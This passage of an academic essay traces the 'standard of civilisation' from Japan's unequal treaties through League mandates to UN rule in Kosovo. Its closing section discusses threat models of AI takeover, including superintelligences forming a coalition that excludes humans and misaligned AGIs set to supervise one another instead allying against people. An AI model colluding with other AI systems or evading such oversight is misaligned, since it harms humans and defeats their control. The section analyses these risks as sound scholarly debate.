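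Nobody had codified these requirements at the time, and they could change whenever European governments did. Each government with privileges in Japan judged for itself when to give them up, and none wanted its merchants to lose an advantage that their rivals kept. In 1878 the United States agreed to let Japan set its own tariffs, but only if the other powers did the same. They refused, and the agreement never took effect.

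In the jurist James Lorimer's scheme, "civilised" humanity received full political recognition, "barbarous" humanity partial recognition, and "savage" humanity only the recognition due to any human being. Suzuki notes that Japan fell in the middle group, with China, Persia and Siam.

### The treaties of 1858

The American naval officer Matthew Perry brought warships to Japan in 1853 and obtained a limited treaty the next year. In 1858 the American consul, Townsend Harris, asked for full trading rights. Britain and France had just defeated China, and Harris warned that their fleets would soon arrive with harsher demands. The shogunate, the military government that ruled in the emperor's name, signed a trade treaty in July and similar treaties with the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and France by October.

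Under these treaties, an American or a Briton accused of a crime against a Japanese person was tried by his own consul. The treaties also fixed the duties Japan could charge on foreign goods, and after a show of naval force in 1865 the powers had most of them cut to 5 percent. The treaties had no expiry date. Japan lost much less than Lagos had in its treaty against the slave trade, since Japan kept its army, its foreign relations and control of its coast. But because the Japanese government could not raise tariffs, it had to find money elsewhere, and in the 1870s most of its revenue came from a tax on farmers' land.

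The consular courts caused more anger. In October 1886 the British steamer *Normanton* sank off the Japanese coast. The captain and most of the European crew escaped in lifeboats, but all of the about 25 Japanese passengers drowned. A British consular court in Kobe cleared the captain. After a public outcry, another British court, in Yokohama, sent him to prison for three months.

### How Japan got rid of the consular courts

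The shogunate fell in 1868, and the new Meiji government wanted to revise the treaties. From 1871 to 1873 a large mission under Iwakura Tomomi travelled through America and Europe, where it learned that the powers would not give up their courts in Japan until the country had laws they trusted. At a dinner in Berlin, Bismarck told the mission's members that great powers appealed to international law when it suited them and used force when it did not, so a small country had to make itself strong.

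Japan took both pieces of advice. The French jurist Gustave Boissonade drafted criminal codes that came into force in 1882 and pressed the government to abolish judicial torture. A constitution followed in 1889 and a complete civil code in 1898. Officials also tried to look European. In 1883 the foreign minister, Inoue Kaoru, opened a hall in Tokyo where ministers and their wives, in Western evening dress, danced with foreign diplomats.

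By 1887 Inoue had nearly reached a deal under which the powers would close their consular courts. In return, foreign judges would form the majority in cases involving foreigners, and Japan would show the powers its new codes in advance. Boissonade himself objected that this was worse than the existing treaties, and the outcry forced Inoue to resign. His successor, Okuma Shigenobu, offered to put foreign judges only on the highest court. In 1889 a nationalist threw a bomb at him, and he lost a leg.

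Britain finally agreed to a new treaty on 16 July 1894. Its consular courts in Japan would close once the country's legal codes were in force, but not for at least five years. British subjects could then live and trade outside the treaty ports. The other powers made similar agreements, and extraterritoriality ended in the summer of 1899.

Britain signed the treaty nine days before Japan and China began fighting, so Japan's victory in that war cannot explain the decision. Legal reform clearly mattered, but Britain also wanted Japan's friendship for strategic reasons, because Russia was building a railway to the Pacific. Japanese politicians were also threatening to renounce the old treaties. Reform was probably necessary, but it was not enough on its own. The Ottoman Empire had introduced commercial and criminal codes on French models by 1858, yet foreign consular courts still operated there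 well into the next century.

### Taiwan and the Ryukyu Islands

Japan began applying the test to others long before passing it. In 1871 indigenous people in Taiwan killed 54 shipwrecked travellers from the Ryukyu Islands, a small kingdom that paid tribute to both China and Japan. The next year Charles LeGendre, a former American consul in China, became an adviser to the Japanese government. He argued that a state could claim sovereignty over "savage" land only if it civilized the inhabitants. China governed western Taiwan but had not done this in the east, so he thought a civilized country could take over the east. In 1873 Chinese officials told a Japanese diplomat that some of the island's people were beyond their control, and the foreign minister reported this to Tokyo as if it settled the matter.

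Japanese troops landed in Taiwan in May 1874. The government announced that it was punishing murderers, but LeGendre had called punishment the "ostensible object" and annexation the real one, and the office in charge of the expedition was officially called the "Colonization Office" in English. Suzuki, drawing on the historian Robert Eskildsen's study of Japanese press coverage, notes that popular prints often showed the Taiwanese as cannibals, for which there was very little evidence, and the Japanese soldiers in Western uniforms. The troops left in December after China agreed to pay compensation. More than 500 soldiers had died, nearly all from disease.

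Japan then forbade the king of Ryukyu to send tribute to China, justifying the order by international law. When the Chinese minister in Tokyo protested, the foreign minister replied that China's investiture of Ryukyuan kings was only a ceremony, like the pope's recognition of European kings. Ryukyuan officials appealed to the American, French and Dutch legations, because their kingdom had signed treaties with all three countries in the 1850s. The appeal did not save the kingdom, and Suzuki thinks it made Japan act sooner. In 1879 Japan turned the islands into a prefecture and moved the king to Tokyo.

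### Korea, from treaty to annexation

In September 1875 a Japanese warship approached the Korean forts at Kanghwa Island and drew their fire, almost certainly on purpose. Chinese officials cited their translation of Wheaton's textbook on international law to argue that the ship had no right to survey so close to the shore. The Japanese envoy, Mori Arinori, answered that Korea was outside international law because it had signed no treaties. Japan then sent two other envoys to Korea with warships. The Koreans pointed out that the two countries had traded for three hundred years without a treaty, and the Japanese replied that nobody traded that way any more.

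The agreements that Korea signed in 1876 resembled Japan's own unequal treaties, and on tariffs they were harsher.

| | Japan, 1858 | Korea, 1876 | Japan under the 1894 treaty with Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials of foreigners | By their own consuls | By Japanese officials, if the accused was Japanese | By Japanese courts, from 1899 |
| Import duties | Fixed by treaty, later mostly at 5 percent | None on Japanese goods until 1883 | Fixed for some goods until 1911 |
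| Reciprocity | No consular courts for Japanese abroad | No consular courts for Koreans in Japan | Similar rights for each country's subjects in the other |

The treaty's first article nevertheless used the language of toleration, calling Korea an independent state with the same rights as Japan. Korea paid tribute to China and could ask it for help, but if Korea was independent in the European sense, China had no right to interfere. Declaring a weak state equal could therefore separate it from its protector.

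Li Hongzhang, one of China's most powerful officials, saw the danger and urged the Koreans to make treaties with Western powers as well, comparing this to using one poison against another. With his help, Korea signed a treaty with the United States in 1882. Each side promised its good offices if a third power treated the other unjustly.

China and Japan went to war over Korea in 1894. Japan won, and in April 1895 China recognized Korea's independence and ceded Taiwan and the Liaodong peninsula in southern Manchuria. Within a week Russia, Germany and France demanded that Japan return the peninsula to China. Japan complied, and three years later Russia leased part of it. Japan kept Taiwan, where local leaders proclaimed a republic and Japanese troops fought for five months to occupy the main towns. The first governor-general, Kabayama Sukenori, had taken part in the expedition of 1874. In 1896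 Japan obtained extraterritoriality in China, three years before it was free of foreign consular courts at home. A treaty of 1871 had given both countries this privilege on equal terms, but now only Japan had it.

Before Japan took control of Korea's foreign relations in 1905, it made sure that the United States, Britain and Russia would not object. In July the American secretary of war, William Howard Taft, told the Japanese prime minister that he approved of Japanese control, and the prime minister denied that Japan had designs on the Philippines. In August Britain, Japan's ally since 1902, recognized Japan's paramount interests in Korea, and Japan recognized Britain's special interest in the security of India's frontier. In September Russia, which had just lost a war to Japan, gave up its claims to influence in Korea. In November, with Japanese soldiers around the palace, Korean ministers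 signed a treaty that made their country a protectorate. The Korean emperor, Kojong, sought the American help promised in 1882, but the secretary of state, Elihu Root, declined to act and cited the new treaty with Japan. Agreements among strong states had left Korea without foreign support, as the weaker causal claim predicts. However, Japan already had troops in Korea and might have taken control without these agreements.

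In 1907 Kojong sent three envoys to the second peace conference at The Hague. The conference did not admit them because Japan now conducted Korea's diplomacy. Japan then forced Kojong to abdicate. It acquired a veto over Korean laws and senior appointments that year, took over the courts and prisons in 1909 and the police in June 1910, and annexed the country that August. Under the 1905 treaty, the protectorate was to last until Korea had attained national strength, but the treaty did not specify how strength would be measured or who would decide whether Korea had attained it.

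### What Japan learned

Suzuki calls international society "Janus-faced" because its members tried to coexist with one another but also claimed a duty to civilize everyone else, by force if necessary. Japanese leaders met the coercive side first, when Perry's ships arrived, and later studied both. In Suzuki's account, they came to believe that a civilized power should reform neighbours they saw as backward. Japan therefore sent the expedition to Taiwan and made the treaty with Korea partly to show that it belonged among such powers. Earlier English School histories mainly covered Japan's new embassies and law codes, and treated its imperialism as a separate subject.

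Historians have offered other motives. Marlene Mayo sees the Taiwan expedition as an outlet for the anger of the samurai, the old warrior class, whose stipends the government was cutting. Suzuki answers that detailed plans for a colony existed in 1872, well before the samurai rebellion of 1874. Fear of Russia is harder to dismiss as a motive. Japanese leaders worried that Russia would take Korea, and this could have led them to seize it even if they had no wish to prove anything to Europeans. Japan had also invaded Korea in the 1590s, when European ideas of civilization had no influence on it.

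China's conduct complicates Suzuki's contrast between China and Japan. He argues that China adopted European methods out of expediency and, unlike Japan, did not seek a new identity as a civilized power. Yet China also obtained consular jurisdiction in Korea in 1882 and later stationed a resident there who interfered heavily in the government. A state could evidently adopt Europe's coercive methods without seeking such an identity. Suzuki's argument is therefore more convincing about how Japan justified and presented its expansion than about why it expanded.

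Some Japanese drew a bitter lesson from their country's success. In 1906 the art critic Okakura Kakuzo wrote that Westerners had considered Japan barbarous while it practised the arts of peace, but called it civilized once it began slaughtering people on Manchurian battlefields.

### The Ottoman Empire and Latin America

The Ottoman Empire won formal admission to the European system more than forty years before Japan escaped extraterritoriality, but it remained under European supervision. In the Treaty of Paris of 1856, which ended the Crimean War, the great powers admitted the sultan's government to the public law and concert of Europe and promised to respect its independence and territory. The Ottoman delegate, Ali Pasha, asked them to end extraterritoriality too. They agreed that it needed revision, but did not give it up until 1923. At the Congress of Berlin in 1878, they also rearranged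 much of the sultan's European territory.

Latin American states were in a better legal position. European governments began to recognize them in the 1820s and generally had no consular courts there. But France invaded Mexico in the 1860s and installed an Austrian archduke as emperor, and in 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela to collect debts. *Between Civilisation and Barbarism*, a study of the region's lawyers, describes how they saw themselves as descendants of Europeans and part of the centre, while challenging that centre with ideas of their own. The Argentine jurist Carlos Calvo, for example, argued that foreigners with a grievance should go to the local courts like everyone else and not call on their own governments to intervene.

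*Seeing the Berlin Conference from the Periphery* examines how diplomats from Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico reacted to the conference of 1884–85. They feared that new rules for claiming land in Africa would endanger their own countries' remote territories, over which their governments often had little control. They opposed European intervention but embraced the idea of civilization. That idea was useful to Argentina's government, which was just then completing its military conquest of the indigenous peoples of Patagonia.

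### More than two ranks

A division of states into only civilized and uncivilized does not fit the Ottoman Empire, Venezuela or the Japan of the 1880s well. Keene returned to this problem in a 2014 article in *Millennium*. The article's title places the standard of civilization in a nineteenth-century "international social space", a phrase that allows for many positions rather than just inside and outside. Butcher (2020), in *Nature's Empire*, cites the article for a further division among civilized states, in which the great powers formed a club above the rest.

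Japan's rise fits this picture. Japan gained equal jurisdiction in 1899, but Britain did not raise its legation in Tokyo to an embassy until 1905, after the victory over Russia. At that time great powers seldom sent ambassadors except to one another.

Divided sovereignty helps to explain how there could be so many ranks, since a country might lose control of its tariffs but keep control of its diplomacy. One state could therefore be subject to some rules from each of Keene's two sets, which weakens the objection. The objection still counts against any version of the thesis that sorts all states into two groups.

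Tzouvala (2020), in *The Standard of Civilisation in the Nineteenth Century*, finds two lines of argument within the standard. Under the "logic of improvement", a society could win equal rights by becoming modern and capitalist. The "logic of biology" ranked peoples by supposed racial differences, which no reform could remove. Japan faced both, winning equal treaties through reform but failing to get a racial equality clause into the League of Nations covenant at the 1919 Paris peace conference. Eleven of the seventeen committee members present supported the clause, but US President Woodrow Wilson, who was chairing, ruled that it needed unanimity. Tzouvala also argues that lawyers from middle-ranking countries reworked the idea of civilization to serve their own ruling classes. Japan's treatment of Korea suggests that weaker nations could suffer as a result.

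Butcher disputes the sharp division on other grounds. Charles Darwin's theory of evolution placed all human beings under the same natural laws, and writers who applied it to politics described all nations as competing in one struggle for existence, which Europeans could lose. In 1898 Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, spoke of living and dying nations and predicted that the living would gradually take the territory of the dying. He did not name the dying nations, but many people in Spain thought he meant their country.

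In *Darwinism in Global International Thought, c.1859–1914*, a later thesis supervised by Keene, Butcher (2023) calls this way of thinking a "standard of nature" that competed with the standard of civilization. This thinking spread well beyond Europe. The American zoologist Edward Morse began lecturing on evolution in Tokyo in 1877, and the translator Yan Fu introduced Darwin's ideas to a wide Chinese readership in 1895, the year Japan defeated China. Butcher finds that weak states could use these ideas as readily as strong ones.

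This evidence concerns what people wrote and believed. The treaties still referred to law and good government, and Japan ended the consular courts' jurisdiction by satisfying the powers about its legal codes. But Butcher's work shows that some Europeans and Asians had stopped thinking in terms of two separate worlds decades before 1945, the usual date given for the end of the dual order. The standard of civilization had at least offered the prospect of equality to nations that met it, whereas under the newer idea of a struggle for existence, a nation was safe only while it was strong. Kato Hiroyuki, a Japanese scholar who had once defended natural rights, withdrew his earlier books and in 1882 used evolutionary theory to argue that no such rights existed.

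## League mandates and the United Nations

Some Europeans and Asians had stopped believing in two separate worlds before 1900, but the laws and institutions that kept those worlds apart lasted longer. According to Keene, these laws and institutions broke down in the first half of the twentieth century, as non-Europeans gained recognition and Europeans began to accuse one another of barbarism.

### Civilization as a charge against Europeans

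German troops burned the university library at Louvain in August 1914, and the Allied press called them Huns. In October, ninety-three German scholars and artists replied with an appeal to the civilized world. They wrote that nations which set Mongols and Negroes against the white race had no right to call themselves defenders of civilization.

In 1919 the Allies refused to return Germany's colonies, partly because, they said, it had failed in the work of colonial civilization. They had a strong case in South West Africa, where German forces had killed most of the Herero people in a war that began in 1904. A British report documented the killings in 1918, but in 1926, when South Africa ruled the territory and wanted the German settlers' goodwill, the local white assembly voted to have copies destroyed. The Allies also required Poland, Romania and several other eastern European states to sign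 treaties protecting minorities, though the great powers, as at Berlin in 1878, accepted no such obligations themselves.

Nazi Germany then used colonial methods inside Europe. When Hitler occupied the Czech lands in March 1939, he called them a protectorate, left a Czech president and government in office, and took over foreign relations and defence. In private he compared the Russian territory he meant to conquer to British India. Aimé Césaire, a poet and politician from Martinique, argued in 1950 that Europeans could not forgive Hitler for using on white people the methods they had reserved for Arabs, Indians and Africans.

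Keene's account of this change is persuasive, although the change began before 1914. Frederick II compared his new Polish subjects to the Iroquois in the 1770s. By 1919, the great powers were willing to judge even one of their own, Germany, in these terms and take its colonies away.

### Article 22 and the three classes of mandate

The Allies had occupied Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces, and several wanted to annex what they held. President Wilson opposed annexation. Jan Smuts, a South African general and minister, had suggested that the new League of Nations should supervise territories that the Russian, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires had lost. He left out the German colonies in Africa and the Pacific, whose inhabitants he considered incapable of governing themselves. The peace conference adopted his idea but dropped the European territories and added the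 colonies. The mandate system, the first institution meant to replace colonial conquest, therefore kept the distinction between Europe and the rest of the world.

The result was Article 22 of the League's founding treaty, the Covenant, reproduced in the United Nations' *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*. It concerned peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world. It declared their well-being and development a "sacred trust of civilization" and made "advanced nations" their tutors on the League's behalf. The powers of these nations, called mandatories, varied with each people's supposed stage of development.

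| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territories | Iraq; Palestine with Transjordan; Syria with Lebanon | Tanganyika; Ruanda-Urundi; Cameroon and Togoland, each divided between Britain and France | South West Africa; New Guinea; Western Samoa; Nauru; Germany's Pacific islands north of the equator |
| Supposed stage | Nearly ready for independence | In need of outside administration | Best governed as part of the mandatory's own territory |
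| Mandatory's role | Advice and assistance | Full administration, with a ban on the slave trade and limits on military training | Rule under its own laws, with safeguards for the inhabitants |

Class B mandatories had to give other League members equal opportunities for trade. Class C mandatories did not, which suited Australia because it wanted to keep Japanese traders and immigrants out of New Guinea. Japan had been free of consular courts for only twenty years, and it now governed the islands north of the equator as a mandatory itself.

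The drafters promised that the wishes of class A peoples would be "a principal consideration" in the choice of mandatory. In 1919 an American commission found that most Syrians opposed French rule. Britain had supported the Arab leader Faisal during the war, but it had also agreed with France in 1916 to divide the region. Britain withdrew its troops from Syria in late 1919. The Allies assigned the country to France the following April, and in July a French army defeated Faisal's forces and took Damascus. Like the sultan of Zanzibar, Faisal lost British support because Britain had made a deal with another European power.

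Article 22 applied only to territories that the losers of the war had given up. Belgium, for example, had to report to the League on Ruanda-Urundi but not on the neighboring Congo.

### The Permanent Mandates Commission

The Berlin Act of 1885 promised to improve Africans' lives but required no reports on that promise. Under Article 22 of the League's Covenant, each mandatory power had to report every year, and a permanent commission examined the reports and advised the League's Council. The commission first met in 1921. Most of its members came from countries that held no mandates, and none came from a mandated territory.

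The commission questioned officials from the mandatory powers in Geneva, but it could not visit the territories. Inhabitants could send it petitions only through the government they were complaining about. In 1926 the commission asked whether it might sometimes hear petitioners in person, and the mandatory powers refused.

The weakness of the League's Permanent Mandates Commission was obvious after South Africa sent aircraft in 1922 to bomb the Bondelswarts, a Nama people in South West Africa who had resisted a tax on dogs. More than a hundred people died. Haiti's delegate, Dantès Bellegarde, raised the attack in the League's Assembly. The commission criticized the administration, but the official who had led the attack stayed in office.

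The commission had more success challenging legal claims. When South Africa claimed sovereignty over South West Africa in a treaty with Portugal, the commission objected that a mandatory was not sovereign. Some lawyers thought the League was sovereign, others the Allies or the inhabitants, and others thought several parties shared sovereignty. Sovereignty was still divided, but the government that exercised most of the powers could no longer claim the territory as its own.

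Times Higher Education's *The Guardians*, a review of Susan Pedersen's history of the commission, reports her argument that the commission's oversight made imperial government "more burdensome" and led many people to ask whether direct rule was worth the trouble. If so, the commission helped to end empire more by subjecting governments to public questioning they disliked than by protecting the people they ruled.

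### What Britain kept in Iraq

Iraq became independent in 1932, the only one of the fourteen mandates to do so under the League. Britain had put down a costly revolt there in 1920 and installed Faisal as king the next year. In 1929 it announced that it would support Iraq's admission to the League, which would end the mandate.

In 1931 the commission drew up conditions for judging when a people could stand alone. They included a settled government, the ability to keep the peace and defend the country, sufficient revenue, and courts that gave everyone regular justice. Governments had applied the old standard of civilization for decades without agreeing on such a list. But the commission could only advise, and several members doubted that Iraq would protect its Kurds and Assyrian Christians. The British high commissioner, Francis Humphrys, answered that Britain would bear the moral responsibility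 if Iraq proved unworthy of its trust. In August 1933, ten months after Iraq joined the League, Iraqi soldiers killed hundreds of Assyrians around the town of Simele.

Britain had already secured its own interests in *The Anglo-Iraqi Treaty of 1930* (1930), which took effect when Iraq joined the League.

| Power | What passed to Iraq | What Britain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Internal order | Full responsibility | No formal role |
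| Foreign relations | Its own diplomats | Close consultation, and a promise that Iraq would take no position inconsistent with the alliance |
| Defence | Responsibility for defending the country | Air bases near Basra and west of the Euphrates, at sites Britain chose |
| Armed forces | Command of its own army | Any foreign instructors had to be British, and equipment had to match British types |
| Transport | Ownership and administration | Passage for British troops, and use of railways, rivers, ports and airfields in war |
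| Courts and taxes | General authority | Existing immunities for British forces |

The British and Iraqi negotiators described the two kings as independent sovereigns and declared that the bases were in no way an occupation. The treaty was to last twenty-five years. Either side could ask for a new one after twenty, but the new treaty also had to protect Britain's "essential communications". The English text prevailed over the Arabic, so Iraq could not rely on the version in its own language, as Menelik had done.

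Iraq was much freer than an Indian princely state under British paramountcy, which could not conduct diplomacy or appeal to an outside body. But Britain had kept powers it could use in a crisis. After a group of army officers brought Rashid Ali al-Gaylani to power in April 1941, Britain landed troops at Basra and cited its treaty right of transit. It defeated the Iraqi army in May, restored a friendly government and kept troops in the country until 1947.

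The Wilson Center's *Getting Out of Iraq in 1932* adds that Britain kept economic concessions and escaped further international scrutiny. The most valuable concession was oil. The British, Dutch, French and American firms that owned the Iraq Petroleum Company had agreed in 1928 not to seek oil separately in most of the former Ottoman Empire, so Iraq had little chance of playing them off against one another. This restraint among the companies worked against the weaker party, much as Marshall's rule about Indian land did.

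League membership did not make a country safe either. Ethiopia had joined in 1923. Before invading in 1935, Italy told the League that Ethiopia still had slavery and was too backward to deserve equal treatment. The League imposed sanctions on Italy but left out oil. Britain and France, which wanted Italian help against Germany, secretly planned to offer Italy a large part of Ethiopia. A public outcry stopped the plan, but Italy still conquered the country.

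### Two purposes in one Charter

In 1945, the founders of the United Nations wrote both of Keene's purposes into its Charter and applied them to every member. Article 2 provides for toleration by affirming the sovereign equality of states and barring the organization from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". The Charter still allows enforcement under Chapter VII, which lets the Security Council act against threats to peace. Each of the five permanent members can veto such action and so is safe from it.

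Article 55 of the UN Charter contains much of what people once called civilization. Under it, the UN promotes higher living standards, economic and social progress, and human rights for all without distinction of race, sex, language or religion. In Article 56, the members pledge to act together and separately for these goals.

The two articles came into conflict almost at once. In 1946 India complained to the General Assembly about South Africa's laws against people of Indian descent. Smuts, by then South Africa's prime minister, replied that the matter was domestic. The Assembly sided with India by 32 votes to 15. India's government, still months from independence, had used human rights against a state ruled by Europeans, the reverse of what had happened in the nineteenth century.

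The domestic jurisdiction clause was intended to protect a people's way of life from outsiders, but colonial powers also used it to protect their empires. France insisted that Algeria was part of France, and its delegation walked out when the Assembly voted in 1955 to discuss the Algerian war.

The Charter set up a trusteeship system with stronger supervision for most of the former mandates. Self-government or independence was now a goal for every trust territory. A Trusteeship Council could send missions and hear petitioners in person. In 1954 one mission suggested that Tanganyika might govern itself within twenty to twenty-five years. Britain thought this was too soon, but Tanganyika became independent in 1961.

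The new system had serious gaps. South Africa refused to place South West Africa under trusteeship. The United States tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands while it held them as a trust territory, and the tests continued after islanders petitioned the UN in 1954 to stop them. Ordinary colonies remained outside trusteeship, although their rulers had to send the UN economic and social information about them.

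### Resolution 1514 and the question of readiness

Seventeen countries, sixteen of them African, joined the United Nations in 1960 and changed the General Assembly. On 14 December that year, the Assembly adopted a declaration on colonial independence, *A/RES/1514(XV)* (1960), usually called Resolution 1514. In the third paragraph, the Assembly declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

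This removed the premise of Article 22. A colonial government could no longer justify its rule by arguing that its subjects could not yet stand alone, even if it sincerely believed this. The declaration also called for the transfer of all powers "without any conditions or reservations", which would have ruled out a bargain like Britain's with Iraq.

The Congo had just shown how dangerous unprepared independence could be. When Belgium left in June 1960, fewer than thirty Congolese had university degrees. The army mutinied within days, Belgian troops returned, and the province of Katanga seceded with Belgian help. Supporters of gradual change could point to this disaster. But Belgium had controlled Congolese education for half a century, so under a test of readiness, it could have prolonged its rule by neglecting its duties. By rejecting such a test, the Assembly removed that incentive, though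 it did not supply the missing doctors and administrators.

*United Nations General Assembly Resolution 1514*, an account of the proceedings, records that 43 African and Asian countries sponsored the declaration and that it passed by 89 votes to none, with Britain, France and the United States among the nine abstentions. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first proposed the subject. Rivalry between the Soviet Union and the West helped the new states, because both sides wanted their friendship and neither wanted to vote openly for colonialism. During the debate, a Philippine delegate remarked that the peoples of eastern Europe also lacked political freedom, which infuriated Khrushchev.

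The declaration protected peoples in colonies far better than peoples inside existing states. Its sixth paragraph condemned any attempt to break up a country's territory. The next day, the Assembly described the colonies on which governments had to report as geographically separate from the countries ruling them. Belgium had argued for years that the same duties should cover Indigenous peoples within independent states. It had an obvious interest in embarrassing its critics, but its argument had some merit, since the Assembly's definition did not count the Cherokees, for example, as a colonial people.

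### The UN government of Kosovo

Both purposes appear in a single document on Kosovo, a Serbian province with a large Albanian majority. During the war of 1998–99, Yugoslav forces drove about 850,000 people out of Kosovo. Serbia and Montenegro together made up the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia at the time. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks without the Security Council's approval, which Russia and China would have blocked.

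The UN Security Council's *S/RES/1244 (1999)*, adopted on 10 June 1999, reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty and territorial integrity but also created a UN administration in Kosovo to run civil services, maintain law and order, protect human rights and build institutions of self-government. Yugoslavia had agreed to this under bombardment, as Lagos had agreed to Britain's treaty in 1852. The Council could also rely on its Chapter VII powers as a legal basis.

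That July the UN's representative issued a regulation giving himself all legislative and executive authority, including control of the courts. Yugoslavia remained sovereign in Kosovo but could exercise almost no powers of government there. From 2002 the UN pursued a policy called "standards before status", under which Kosovo had to make progress in eight areas, including democratic institutions, the rule of law, minority rights and property rights, before talks on its future could begin. The policy was an unusually detailed version of the test that governments had once applied to Japan, and it again made unreadiness a reason for delay. After riots in March 2004 killed nineteen people, the UN began to fear that delay was itself dangerous. Talks opened in 2006, although Kosovo had only partly met the standards.

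UN rule in Kosovo resembled colonial rule only in part. The UN brought no settlers, collected no tribute, and was instructed from the start to hand its powers to local institutions. Most Kosovo Albanians welcomed it because it let refugees return and kept Yugoslav forces out, but many Serbs and Roma fled revenge attacks that international troops failed to prevent.

The mission has proved harder to end than to create. The Council established it for twelve months, to continue after that unless the Council decided otherwise, so any permanent member can veto its closure. Kosovo declared independence in 2008 and has governed itself for years, but the mission remains, with few of its original functions. In October 2026 the American delegate, Tammy Bruce, called for its closure, according to Zëri's *SHBA-ja godet fort në OKB* (2026). Russia and China opposed this, as Sufaj reported in *Përplasje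 mes fuqive të mëdha në OKB për Kosovën* (2026). The Government of Serbia's *Наставак ангажмана УНМИК-а од кључног значаја за стабилност на Космету* calls the mission's continuation essential to stability.

### Whether human rights continue the civilizing order

Kosovo fits Keene's view that the present order still contains both purposes, toleration and civilization. He also sees the influence of older ideas about civilization in development agencies, in pressure on governments to become democratic, and in peremptory norms, rules such as the ban on genocide that bind every state whether or not it has agreed to them.

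A defender of human rights can reply that two practices with similar aims may still differ. The powers that imposed religious conditions on the Balkans in 1878 accepted none themselves, whereas a human rights treaty binds all its parties equally. More than 170 states have joined the main treaty on civil and political rights. A government that joins accepts limits on how it may treat people without handing its courts or taxes to a foreign power.

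The history of these rights also supports the reply. In 1950 Britain, France and Belgium wanted to be able to exclude their colonies from the planned human rights treaties. A Belgian delegate argued that such rules presupposed a high degree of civilization, but the Assembly refused to allow the exclusion. If human rights had simply been the civilizing mission under a new name, colonial governments should have been keener to apply them in the colonies.

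Former colonies also helped to write the rules. Basu Mellish (2026), in *An English School Analysis of Colonialism*, argues that their leaders used Resolution 1514 to create a new framework for claiming both rights and sovereignty. In it, they called foreign domination a denial of human rights and asked all states to observe the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and stay out of one another's internal affairs. They evidently considered rights and sovereignty compatible.

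Consent is the weaker part of the reply. Peremptory norms bind states whether or not they consent, and a poor government may sign a treaty because its lenders expect it to. If a government refuses to sign, its subjects can be left unprotected, and they may want outside help more than they want their rulers to be independent, as did the German peasants who sued their princes in the emperor's courts. Equal application is a better defence, but the rules are written to apply equally much more than they are enforced equally. Until 2016 the International Criminal Court had opened full investigations only in Africa, and the permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against themselves and their allies.

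In Kosovo the UN did not fully hold itself to the rights it was there to promote. It gave its mission immunity from the local courts, and in 2002 Kosovo's ombudsperson complained that UN rule had removed people from international human rights protection. From 1999 the UN housed about 600 displaced Roma in camps contaminated with lead, some for years. In 2016 an advisory panel found that the mission had violated their rights, and it recommended compensation. The UN expressed regret and set up a voluntary fund for community projects but did not compensate the families.

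## Whether peace among AI systems would protect people

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in 2009 that people who worry about future robots think too much about the robots' values and too little about law. He compared the problem to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has few skills to sell, so she mainly needs neighbours who respect her property. Hanson thought people could live comfortably on what they owned among far more capable robots if the robots dealt with them under the same law that kept the peace among robots. In Keene's account, European states dealt with the peoples they colonized under different rules from the ones they followed with each other.

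Hanson's argument matters most in what writers on AI call a multipolar future, where several powerful AI systems have different goals or owners and none dominates. If one system could defeat all the others combined, it would not need a law to coexist with them, so people could not hope to be protected by such a law.

### A Native American who trusted Europe's laws

The colonial reply to Hanson appears in a comment on a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai about how easily AI systems might coordinate. The comment is apparently by Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress. In *48*, an episode of his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan (2026) names Kokotajlo as a notable advocate of the broader argument that technologically advanced societies have sometimes killed less advanced ones and taken their property.

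The commenter points out that Europeans fought one another constantly, yet divided much of the world among themselves more or less peacefully. He imagines a follower of Hanson in a Native American tribe who advises his people to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power, as Europeans did. He writes that this man would have been "disastrously wrong". AI systems with different designs and owners might likewise compete fiercely and still leave people out of every deal they made.

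The history of North America supports this only in part. Rivalry among the Europeans fighting over the continent protected Indian nations for a while, so the imagined adviser would have been right about the balance of power at first but wrong to expect it to last. Law protected them less. The Cherokees won in the Supreme Court and were still forced off their land. Japan later followed something close to his advice and succeeded, but it also built a modern army and navy.

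Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), reached the same conclusion without relying on the history. When Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, asked him on Twitter why a balance of power among AI systems could not keep the law in force, Yudkowsky answered that superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any person) could verify one another's commitments and would form "a natural coalition that excludes mammals". D'Angelo objected that prosecutors and defence lawyers also share a jargon and deal with each other more often than with the citizens they represent, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that lawyers acting together could not casually exterminate everyone else.

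*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), applies this to property. Two AI systems could agree on what belongs to each of them without treating anything as belonging to people. If one system took people's things, the others might not see it as a thief, just as a farmer's neighbours don't see him as a thief for taking a hen's eggs. The hen is a poor comparison, because hens cannot sign contracts or explain what they own. The supplement also gives the example that people until recently did not respect the property of other cultures. This example is much stronger, because Europe's empires respected one another's colonies while taking land from people who could explain that it was theirs.

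### How the strong leave the weak out of a bargain

Some people hope to control misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals their makers did not intend, by setting them against one another. One system might supervise another, for example. Since their goals differ, they would have no obvious reason to conspire. Thane Ruthenis attacked this hope in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people do.)

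Earlier critics had relied on abilities that AI systems might have and people lack. The systems might reason so similarly that each could predict the others and keep a bargain that none had proposed. They might inspect one another's code, or jointly build a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals. Ruthenis finds these ideas plausible but unnecessary. He thinks it is enough that the strong bargain with one another more often, and more precisely, than with the weak. Each meeting gives the strong another chance to defend their interests, so the outcome gradually comes to suit them.

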